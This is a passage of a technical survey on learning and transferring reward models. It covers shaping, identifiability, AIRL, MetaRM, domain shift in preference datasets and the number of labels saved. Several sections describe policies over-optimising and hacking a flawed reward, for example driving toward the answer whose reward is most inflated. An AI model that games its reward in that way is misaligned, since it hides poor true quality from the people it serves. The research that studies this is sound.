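Suppose a robot can press one of two switches. Switch a turns a lamp on, switch b leaves it off, and the lamp then stays that way. A person wants the lamp on, so the true reward is 1 for each step that it is on. Rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay (a discount factor γ of 0.9), so pressing a is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

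A reward model could instead learn that pressing button a is good in itself. In a second room, button b turns the lamp on and button a does nothing.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a | 0 | 9 |
| Pressing b | 0 | 0 |
| Each later step with the lamp on | 1 | 0 |
| Each later step with the lamp off | 0 | 0 |
| Total after a, first room | 9 | 9 |
| Total after b, first room | 0 | 0 |
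| Total after a, second room | 0 | 9 |
| Total after b, second room | 9 | 0 |

If people compare complete runs by their total reward, both rewards predict the same answers in the first room, so no number of labels from that room can distinguish them. In the second room, a policy trained on the learned reward presses a and leaves the lamp off permanently.

### Potential-based shaping

The learned reward in the table is a disguised version of the true one. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a reward R leads to the same best policies after the change

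R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and Φ any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. This is potential-based shaping. In the example, the potential is 10 with the lamp on and 0 with it off. Pressing a then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and each later step with the lamp on earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Over a complete run, the potential that one step adds is subtracted at the next, so the total changes only by the potential of the starting state. That change is the same for every run from the same start.

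Written this way, shaping is harmless in the second room too, because the bonus depends on the state the robot actually reaches. Pressing b would turn the lamp on and earn the 9 points. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the problem arises when the reward depends only on the state and the action. The bonus for an action is then based on the next state in the source environment, and the model keeps giving that bonus even when the action no longer leads to that state.

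### What comparisons can determine

Shorter clips would have exposed the error. If a person compares one step with the lamp on and one with it off, the true reward predicts a 73% chance that they choose the lit lamp, and the learned reward predicts 50%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of data cannot determine about a reward, even in unlimited quantity.

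| Data from the source environment | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | The rewards of steps that cannot happen there |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and the rewards of steps the agent cannot reach |
| Comparisons of clips, without mistakes | The scale of the reward, sometimes the relative sizes of rewards, and the rewards of impossible steps |
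| Demonstrations by an expert who chooses better actions more often | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |

For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is a run. Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot reveal a constant added to all their rewards. This constant can differ between prompts, but it does not affect how the responses to each prompt rank.

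Even the most informative comparisons can't determine the reward for a step that never happens in the first room. There, b never turns the lamp on, so a network that takes the action and the next state as inputs could score that step −50 and still fit every label. If b turned the lamp on once in 20 tries, clips would include the step, and comparisons could determine its score. The learned reward would then stay correct even if b worked more often in the second room.

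An expert's choices depend only on the average reward of an action's outcomes, so demonstrations cannot determine the reward of each outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's outcome probabilities change in a new environment, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average reward there. The proof requires a reward function that can depend on the next state.

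The advantage of comparisons also relies on people making mistakes in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. A scripted teacher that never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the rewards, not how far apart they are. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. The teacher would rank them the same way if the middle one were worth 2. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two, worth 1.5 on average, should gamble if the middle outcome is worth 1 and not if it is worth 2. Longer clips can help, because two middle outcomes are worth less than one best outcome if each is worth 1, and more if each is worth 2.

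### Rewards that ignore the action

A reward that depends only on the current state cannot pay 9 points for pressing a. Fu and colleagues built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations. AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, while the policy trains to make its steps look like the expert's. The classifier uses the score

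f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

in which g and h are neural networks. The h terms have the form of shaping, so they can absorb it, and the developer carries only g to the new environment.

Fu and colleagues offer a proof that a learned reward that depends only on the state transfers to any dynamics. The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that a chain of links connects every pair of states in the source environment. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step. A state-only reward cannot vary with the action, so any shaping hidden in it must give the same potential to all states that can follow a given state. Because the links connect all states, the potential must be the same everywhere, and the shaping only adds a constant to the reward.

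This argument works when each action has only one possible outcome. With random outcomes, only the average potential has to be the same for every action, and the theorem as stated fails. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give a counterexample in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, although they use it to make a different point. One of their environments has a wanted and an unwanted state, and the unwanted state comes next 75% of the time whatever the agent does. The two states are linked, but because the expert's actions have no effect, the exact reverse of the true reward explains the demonstrations just as well.

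State-only rewards transferred in experiments where the alternatives failed. In one experiment, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose opening moved from the left side to the right. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently, while rewards that included actions sent the point along its old path, which was now blocked. In another, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot without changing its inputs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forward and scored 130. Training on the true reward gave 316, and copying a policy from the undamaged robot gave −59.

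Restricting the reward to a function of the state can make AIRL worse at imitating an expert when the environment doesn't change. On a simulated cheetah, it scored 1,840 with actions in the reward and 892 without them. Part of the difference is probably because the true reward on this benchmark penalizes large actions, which a function of the state cannot express.

These results concern demonstrations, but leaving actions out of the reward should also help when it is learned from comparisons. If the person cares only about states, and the clips cover all of them, the analysis by Skalse and colleagues implies that any state-only reward that fits the comparisons is correct. A developer would still have to know that the person doesn't care which actions the robot takes.

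### Data from several environments

In the lamp example, demonstrations from both rooms would rule out a fixed bonus for pressing a, because the expert presses a in the first room and b in the second.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version for rewards that depend on the state and the action. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 unknown rewards. The expert's action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply 80 independent numbers. This leaves 20 degrees of freedom, one potential for each state. The expert's behavior in a second environment supplies another 80 numbers about the same rewards. If actions have different enough effects in the two environments, the two sets of numbers together determine the reward up to a constant. Observing experts who discount the future at different rates can do the same.

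Cao and colleagues assume that the developer knows the expert's exact action probabilities, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with a finite number of demonstrations, two environments can satisfy the formal condition and still be useless for identifying the reward. They add a second environment to their example, in which the wanted state comes next 75% of the time, except that one action in one state lowers this by a small amount β. The condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the expert is almost indifferent between actions in both environments, so the reversed reward still fits nearly perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward keeps returning to the unwanted state. Identifying the reward depends on whether the effects of actions differ, not on how much the chance of the wanted state differs (25% in the first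 environment and 75% in the second).

Their measure of this difference is an angle θ between the sets of shaping terms that each environment allows. If each expert falls short of the best possible score under the learned reward by at most e, the loss in any new environment is at most

e / [c × sin²(θ/2)]

where c is a constant that depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones. In a simulated grid with wind, rewards learned from experts facing north and east winds transferred better to a south wind when the winds were stronger. The bounds themselves are too loose to say how many demonstrations a developer needs, since under the most common model of the expert they grow exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans.

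A developer who can choose the source environments can use fewer demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) select the environment they expect to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. They collected 100 demonstrations from sets of ten small environments and tested the rewards on 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100.

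| Where the demonstrations came from | Environments all about equally different | Some nearly alike, others isolated |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each of the ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| The most informative each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Variety provided most of the benefit in the first set, and careful selection mattered more in the second. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Some of the most useful mazes were unsolvable, because an expert who wanders evenly through an open maze shows that no reachable square is better than another. Villin and colleagues also prove that more demonstrations cannot correct an error in a part of the reward that no source environment reveals. Their method has been tested only with linear rewards in environments small enough to list every state.

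Another way to narrow the possibilities is to assume that the reward has a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for rewards that change over time, which it also learns from demonstrations. The learned rewards still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour in a grid with new walls and squares that tended to trap the agent.

Work on comparisons is at an earlier stage. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) include comparisons between trajectories as one type of feedback. Many rewards may fit the data, so they look for one that is robust to this ambiguity in the target environment. Their experiment was a three-lane simulation that ran in a few seconds on a laptop, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works for robots.

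Clips from several environments should help for the same reason that demonstrations do. If people also compare clips from the second room, they will see b turn the lamp on, the step that could not be scored from the first room's labels.

### New policies trained on finished reward models

A reward model can fail when used to train a new policy, even in the environment where it was learned. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models in the usual way, alongside a policy that supplied the clips. They then froze each reward model and used it to train a new policy from random weights with the same algorithm.

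In the main experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, labelled by a program whose mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new policies on each. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

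The labelled clips may explain this. Nearly all the clips from a run of 8 million steps showed good running, while those from a run of 1 million steps ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model in the longer run overfitted to good running and could not guide a new policy that had not yet learned to run. The original policy no longer needed that guidance, because it had learned to run while the reward model was still training on worse clips.

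The cheetah's reward model lacked labels on behaviour that people could easily have compared, whereas in the lamp example even unlimited labels would not have helped.

A second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer one and sometimes gave it very high scores by accident. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original, because accidental high scores in one network tended to disappear in the average. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so the usual evaluation would have missed the difference.

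McKinney and colleagues tested only simple tasks with simulated labels, though they note that earlier work found similar failures in Atari games, possibly for other reasons. In another small grid, training the original policy for longer did not harm the new policies.

The test matters most to a developer who reuses a finished reward model without collecting new labels. It matters less for Hejna and Sadigh's method because that method keeps collecting labels as each new policy trains.

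*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more encouraging result for a different kind of reward, an imperfect reward function corrected with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during the repair. The researchers therefore recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as that policy, which limits how much a developer can improve a policy with a reward that has already passed the test.

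## When the target differs from the sources

A reward learned in one environment can fail in another even when people want the same things in both. Transfer can also fail because the responses, the subject or the people differ. These three differences often occur together, but they break different assumptions.

| What differs | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's outputs | After long training, an assistant writes polished, heavily formatted answers unlike any that the labellers compared | The source labels were enough to learn what the tasks share |
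| The subject domain | A reward model trained on everyday chat scores legal advice | Little about the target remains unknown after training on the sources |
| The people | An assistant meets a user with a taste that no source user had | The target belongs to the same family as the sources |

### Drift during training, and MetaRM

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's responses, so they drift away from those that people labelled. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, followed this drift by sampling two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and recording the difference between their scores. As training went on, the variance of these differences shrank, so the reward model was separating the responses less and less. The developers of Llama 2 dealt with drift by repeatedly collecting new comparisons, which is expensive. MetaRM needs only the original labels and some unlabelled responses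 from the current policy. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample k responses to a prompt from the current policy and measure how far apart their scores are: J = (2/k²) × Σ S(|rᵢ − rⱼ|). The sum covers every pair of responses, and S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).
2. Take the meta-step, which moves the weights so as to increase J: θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
3. Compute the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss L on a batch of the original labels, using the temporary weights θ′.
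4. Apply the resulting gradient to the original weights, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′), and discard θ′.

Like first-order MAML, this method computes the gradient at temporary weights and applies it to the original weights. Its inner step uses no labels, unlike MAML's, which fits them.

Because the method discards θ′, the wider score differences may not persist. Suppose a reward model gives length a weight of 0.2, and two current responses differ only in that one is 2 units longer. Their scores differ by 0.4, and a meta-step with η = 1 temporarily raises the weight on length to 0.44. The original labels include two pairs that differ by one unit of length, and the labeller chose the longer response in one pair and the shorter in the other. With a step size of 1, training on these labels lowers the original weight by 0.22 if the gradient is computed at the temporary weight, as in MetaRM, and by 0.10 in ordinary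 training. MetaRM therefore ends with a weight of −0.02 and ordinary training with 0.10. MetaRM's correction is larger because the meta-step first exaggerated a doubtful difference.

Dou and colleagues instead say that the method makes a labelled pair count for more when fitting it and widening the scores require similar changes. In the example, the pair whose label favours the longer response meets this condition, but its push falls from 0.45 to 0.39. If none of the labelled pairs differed in length, neither method would change the weight. MetaRM can use the original labels more effectively, but it adds no information about what people want.

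The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters over several rounds, readjusting the reward model before each round. For 100 prompts, human evaluators then compared the model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The table lists wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 – 20 | 44 – 17 | 54 – 30 |
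| 2 | 63 – 9 | 65 – 8 | 57 – 31 |
| 3 | 72 – 6 | 69 – 2 | 63 – 22 |
| 4 | 68 – 5 | 65 – 12 | 77 – 16 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 69 – 19 |

The policies improved for three or four rounds without any new labels. The declines in the last round are small for a sample of 100 prompts, but GPT-4's judgements showed them too. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while the perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, began to fluctuate. The researchers therefore still needed judgements from people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

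In its best round, MetaRM also beat ordinary reinforcement learning, by 58 to 18 on harmlessness, 67 to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries. But the researchers report no comparison with an ordinary reward model that went through as many rounds, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

### Larger score differences are not necessarily correct

J uses the absolute difference between two scores, so it is the same whichever response scores higher. A reward model that ranked every new pair of responses backwards could have a high J.

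*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the spread of a reward model's scores does matter for training. It measures spread as the variance of the reward across a policy's responses, which equals half the average squared difference between two scores. The time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. Because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model can have low variance and improve a policy far more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores are more spread out.

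Wider differences could thus help MetaRM's policies learn faster, but whether they learn the right things depends on whether the scores rank responses correctly. MetaRM was about as accurate as ordinary training on held-out pairs from the original data, but that test doesn't cover the current policy's responses, which are the ones that matter here. The human evaluations are indirect evidence that enough of the rankings were correct. A more direct test would be to have people label about a hundred pairs of current responses and see how often the reward model agrees.

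Another approach to drift gives more weight to the original labelled responses that resemble the current policy's output. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model with these weights, and reports better results than its baselines on summaries and chat. The method requires the probability of each labelled response under the original policy. Reweighting also can't supply judgements on kinds of response that no labeller saw. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy, which sped up training and improved results on a separate safety test.

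### Six data sets about helpfulness and harmlessness

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied changes of domain in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained reward models on one preference data set, without any target labels, and tested them on others. Three of the data sets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness, but they differ a great deal even within one category. Preferred responses average 56 tokens (word fragments) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People made binary choices for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated responses for UltraFeedback.

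The researchers mainly study weak-to-strong training, in which a small model supervises a larger one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They split each training set in two. A weak teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from the true labels in one half and then labelled the other half with probabilities. A strong student with 8 billion parameters learned only from the teacher's labels. For comparison, they trained a model of the student's size on true labels.

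These comparison models involve no weak teacher, so they isolate the effect of changing the domain. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the Llama versions ranked correctly.

| Test data | Trained on the same data set | Trained on another data set |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 | HelpSteer3: 61.0; UltraFeedback: 64.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | Anthropic Helpful: 67.8; UltraFeedback: 71.3 |
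| UltraFeedback | 77.3 | Anthropic Helpful: 71.5; HelpSteer3: 73.5 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF: 64.9; RAIL: 70.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3 | Anthropic Harmless: 92.6; RAIL: 96.5 |
| RAIL | 91.1 | Anthropic Harmless: 90.2; PKU-SafeRLHF: 81.2 |

Training on another data set lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across the Llama and Qwen models, with drops of about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF was an exception. For both Llama and Qwen, models trained on either of the other harmlessness data sets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels. More relevant labels are evidently not always better, though the reason isn't clear from these experiments.

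The change of domain added more to the error than the weak teacher did. Students trained in the simplest way were 1.0 point behind the comparison model on their own data set and 6.4 points behind on others. Of those 6.4 points, 5.2 would have remained if the students had been trained on true source labels. In one of the worst cases, a student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that data set and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50%. Testing only on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would not have revealed this drop.

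Le and colleagues suspect that training on one data set overwrites general features from pretraining. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance between the two models' hidden states

The hidden states are the numbers in the network's last layer for each token of the response, and λ is 0.0001. Training took about 14% longer.

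In the HelpSteer3 case, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, and also raised it on HelpSteer3 itself. Averaged over all dataset changes, it reduced the shortfall only from 6.4 points to 5.5, close to the 5.2 points that remain with true labels. ANCHOR therefore removed most of the loss from weak labels but almost none of the loss from changing domains. With Qwen, the student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its weak teacher's 59.4%. Other penalty strengths and layers did not fix this.

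When the researchers used the Llama reward models to pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, ANCHOR trained on HelpSteer3 chose correctly 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the simplest student and 55.5% for ANCHOR trained on UltraFeedback. They did not train policies on the reward models. They point out that prompts, writing styles and labelling rules all changed together, so they can't tell which change lowered accuracy.

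### Users outside the training population

A system can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar type of user. In the earlier example, half the users choose the shorter answer 95% of the time, and the other half choose the longer one equally often. Suppose someone who prefers medium-length answers joins them. If their first three comparisons each offer a short answer and a medium one, they pick the medium one, which is the longer of the two, every time. A system that models only the two original types then assigns a 99.99% probability to this user being the type that prefers longer answers, and it starts giving them the longest ones.

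Three rejections of long answers would bring the system back to even odds, but it could not learn to prefer medium-length answers without further training on this user's labels.

This user receives worse answers and then has to supply the extra labels. The developer may not notice the error. Suppose that 5% of users lie outside the training population, and that an update makes predictions 15 points less accurate for them and 1 point more accurate for everyone else. Average accuracy rises by 0.2 points, so a developer who looks only at the average would release the update. Reporting accuracy for the worst-served users, as Cai and colleagues do, would reveal the problem only if the test data included people from outside the training population, and it often leaves them out too.

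Direct evidence on such users is scarce. The annotators changed between the data sets that Le and colleagues compared, but so did everything else.

### Measuring negative transfer

To measure negative transfer, a developer compares the result with training from scratch on the same n target labels:

negative transfer(n) = result from scratch with n labels − result with transfer and the same n labels

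A positive number means the sources did harm. For example, when Xu and colleagues pooled their source tasks, the harm was 4.6 percentage points in familiar houses.

Whether transfer looks useful can depend on the baseline. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels was 11.7 points worse on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on tens of thousands of target labels, but 11 points better than guessing. This transfer is useful to a developer with no target labels, but one with tens of thousands would do better to use them. The source model stops being useful at some number of labels in between, but finding that number would require training models from scratch on target sets of different sizes, which these experiments did not include. Le and colleagues compare their students mainly with the weak teacher, which measures the benefit of a stronger student, not the benefit of transfer.

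Even a correct prior produces some negative transfer. In the earlier example with a single number w (family mean μ, family variance τ², label variance σ²), comparing the expected squared errors with and without the prior shows that the prior does harm when

(w − μ)² > 2τ² + σ²/n

With τ² = 0.25, σ² = 4 and 4 labels, the prior makes estimates worse for tasks more than 1.22 from the mean, or about 2.4 standard deviations, which is only 1.4% of the family. As labels accumulate, the threshold falls towards 1.4 standard deviations, which 16% of the family exceeds, but the harm becomes tiny because the estimates with and without the prior are both nearly right. The prior is the best choice on average across the family, despite the harm to its unusual members.

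### Choosing among imperfect source rewards

A developer often has several source reward models and doesn't know which suits the target. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes using new human labels to choose among them. Each source reward has a matching policy, the one that scores best on it. The developer uses the most promising policy to write responses, people compare those responses, and the target policy learns from the comparisons. The source rewards only influence which responses people see, so their errors don't enter the labels.

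A source policy is useful if it often produces the responses that the best policy π* would give. The researchers measure this with the coverage coefficient, the average of π*(y | x) / π(y | x) over responses drawn from π*. The lowest possible value is 1, and a high value means the source policy rarely produces good responses. Suppose π* gives a good answer 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. A source policy that gives the good answer 40% of the time has a coefficient of 1.7, and one that gives it 1% of the time has a coefficient of 64.

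Nobody can compute the coefficient directly, since π* is unknown. But the usual training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With this penalty, a policy's value J (its average true reward minus the penalty) limits how bad its coverage can be:

coverage ≤ 1 + κ × [J(π*) − J(π)] / β

A policy with a high value must therefore also cover the good responses. This does not hold without the penalty. For example, if two answers are almost equally good, a policy that always gives the slightly worse one has nearly the highest possible value, but it never produces the best answer, so its coefficient is infinite.

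The algorithm spends a share α of its rounds on ordinary learning. In the rest, it uses whichever policy has the highest estimated value among the source policies and one distilled from all the data so far. Its estimates are optimistic for rarely tried sources and conservative for the distilled policy. Huang and colleagues show that with W sources, the total shortfall from the transfer rounds at first grows no faster than W√T over T rounds. The algorithm later switches to the distilled policy, and the shortfall eventually grows as √T, regardless of how complex the class of policies is. If the sources are all poor, the worst-case bound is 1/α times the bound without transfer.

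The guarantee assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R and that the policies under consideration include the best one. Its factor κ grows roughly as exp(2R/β), from about 9 when R/β is 1 to about 490 million when R/β is 10. With κ that large, the bound gives almost no information about coverage unless the source policy is already nearly perfect. For their main result on the total shortfall, the researchers also set α to exp(−R/β), which would leave about one round in 22,000 for ordinary learning when R/β is 10.

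The practical version replaces estimated values with win rates. It uses the source policy that most often beats the current one in human comparisons, and returns to ordinary learning when no source does. A low win rate against a good policy proves that coverage is poor, but a high one doesn't prove that coverage is good.

They tested this version on news summaries, using a language model with only 80 million parameters and a larger reward model in place of human judges. The sources were two formulas that measure similarity to reference summaries and two larger language models. After three rounds, the resulting policy won 54.0% of comparisons against learning without transfer, 53.3% against using only the worst source and 50.6% against using only the best. By the third round, the method had stopped using the sources. It did about as well as choosing the best source in advance, but the gain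 over no transfer was small.

The method also picks one source for all prompts, though different sources may suit prompts on different subjects. If the win rates come from a whole population, the method favours the source that suits most users, which may be a bad one for a user outside the majority.

### How optimisation magnifies an inherited error

A developer who trains a policy directly on a source reward has no new labels to correct the reward's errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the possible effect with a small example in which a language model gives three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which could be a format that source users happened to like.

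| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks 92.5% of pairs of different answers drawn from this model, because its mistakes all involve the rare third answer. But that answer has the highest reward. The next table shows what happens as the penalty β falls and training moves the policy further from its starting point.

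| Penalty β | Divergence from the start | Average reward | Average true quality | Probability of the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.614 | 0.857 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| Close to 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

Mild training improves the answers because it mainly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. Strong training leads to over-optimisation, where the policy favours the answer whose reward is most inflated and true quality ends up well below where it started. The error in the reward existed from the beginning, but it affected only 2% of answers until the policy learned to produce the answers with inflated rewards.

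How far a policy can safely move depends on the number of labels behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the spread of true rewards among responses, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 if every response is relevant and 8.7 if only 1% are. A developer who transfers a reward to a new domain should therefore set K by the number of source labels relevant to the target, not the total number.

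In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and smaller ones learned from between 600 and 300,000 of them. The highest true reward achievable by selecting among up to 8,192 responses rose roughly with the square root of ln M. That form explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels or train policies. They also assumed that the labels reflect the target's own reward. If the source users wanted something else, more of their labels would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong preference.

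A reward model that does well on held-out comparisons can still be over-optimised. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in writing before they judge. On validation tasks, these models consistently beat models that answer directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used to train policies.

An imperfect reward need not lead to a decline, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the outcome depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a reward that held up throughout training. The researchers checked it against an answer key on 25,600 answers per run from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. A correct answer outscored a wrong one 95.6% of the time, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true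 accuracy. The reward slightly undervalued answers overall, which gave the policy little to exploit. In a transferred reward, a bias towards length is more dangerous than slight undervaluing, because any policy can learn to write longer answers.

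## How many labels are saved

The number of labels saved by transferring a reward model depends on which labels a study counts. Hejna and Sadigh report that their meta-learned reward model needs 20 times fewer queries than PEBBLE on robot-arm tasks. That figure includes only labels on the target task, not the 1.5 million labels on source tasks. A program generated both sets of labels from the simulator's true reward.

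Labeling clips with a program takes only computing time, but it requires an existing reward function. A developer may well have one for solved source tasks. On the target task, the program stands in for a person, since a developer who knew the target's reward would not need a reward model. Hejna and Sadigh add that a developer with working source policies but no source rewards can still label clips automatically, by assuming that each task's policy performs that task better than the other policies do.

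The factor of 20 is the ratio between two label budgets that the researchers set in advance. PEBBLE failed with the same budget as their own method and did about as well as that method with 20 times as many labels, so the number it needed lies somewhere in between. Their method may also have needed fewer labels than it received, since half the budget was nearly enough on three of the six tasks.

### The break-even point

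Suppose that a developer collects S labels on source tasks. Training from scratch takes B labels per target task, and transfer takes T labels to reach the same result. The source labels pay for themselves after N target tasks, where

N = S / (B − T)

For the Meta-World experiments, S is 10 tasks × 25 variations × 6,000 labels, or 1.5 million.

| Target task | Labels with transfer (T) | Labels for PEBBLE (B) | Saved per task | Tasks needed to break even |
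|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a window or a door | 200 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Unlocking a door or pressing a button | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 158 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 32 |
| Average of the six tasks | 817 | 16,333 | 15,517 | 97 |

If people had supplied the source labels, the developer would have to train about 97 new tasks of this kind before transfer saved as many labels as the source tasks used. At three to five seconds a label, the source labels would take 1,250 to 2,080 hours. The break-even point depends heavily on B, and would be about 460 tasks if PEBBLE had needed only five times as many labels as the transfer method. But if a program supplies the source labels, transfer saves human effort from the first target task. The method therefore suits a developer who has simulated tasks with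 known rewards much better than one who would have to pay people to label the source tasks.

PrefO2O, which copies preferences to the target task, has a far lower break-even point. It used at most 300 human labels on source tasks and none on the target, so it saves labels overall with the first target task that would otherwise have needed more than 300.

For a personalised assistant, the developer first has to convert the gain in accuracy into labels. In the PRISM experiments of Cai and colleagues, about 640 training users labelled roughly three conversations each, or 1,900 in total. Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a single shared model. If a new user would otherwise have to label ten more conversations to gain that half point, the method saves as much labelling as its training required after 1,900 / 10, or 190, new users. If a new user would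 have to label only one more conversation, it takes 1,900 new users. The experiments don't establish how many conversations the half point is worth, but an assistant with a million users would easily pass either figure.

However, the shared model learned from the same source labels, so the only extra labels personalisation needs are those each new user provides from about three conversations. With them, the reward model gets one more prediction in 200 right than the shared model does.

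On Reddit TLDR, the same calculation is more favourable to personalisation. Meta Reward Modeling reached 69.0% on new users with 100 labels from each of 20 training users and 50 from each of 20 new users. The shared model reached 68.2% with 150 labels from each training user. Both used 3,000 labels in total, so personalisation gained 0.8 points without extra labels. Each further new user would add 50 labels that the shared model would not need.

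### Programs and people as labellers

People make mistakes and skip questions, so their answers contain less information than a scripted teacher's. A perfect answer to a comparison carries at most one bit. If a proportion e of the answers are wrong at random, each carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. This is 0.53 bits with 10% errors and 0.19 bits with 25% errors. A person who skips a fifth of the pairs and answers a tenth of the rest wrongly therefore provides, in 100 questions, no more information than 42 perfect answers. At 25% errors, the level beyond which results declined for Hejna and Sadigh's users, it takes more than five answers to match a perfect one.

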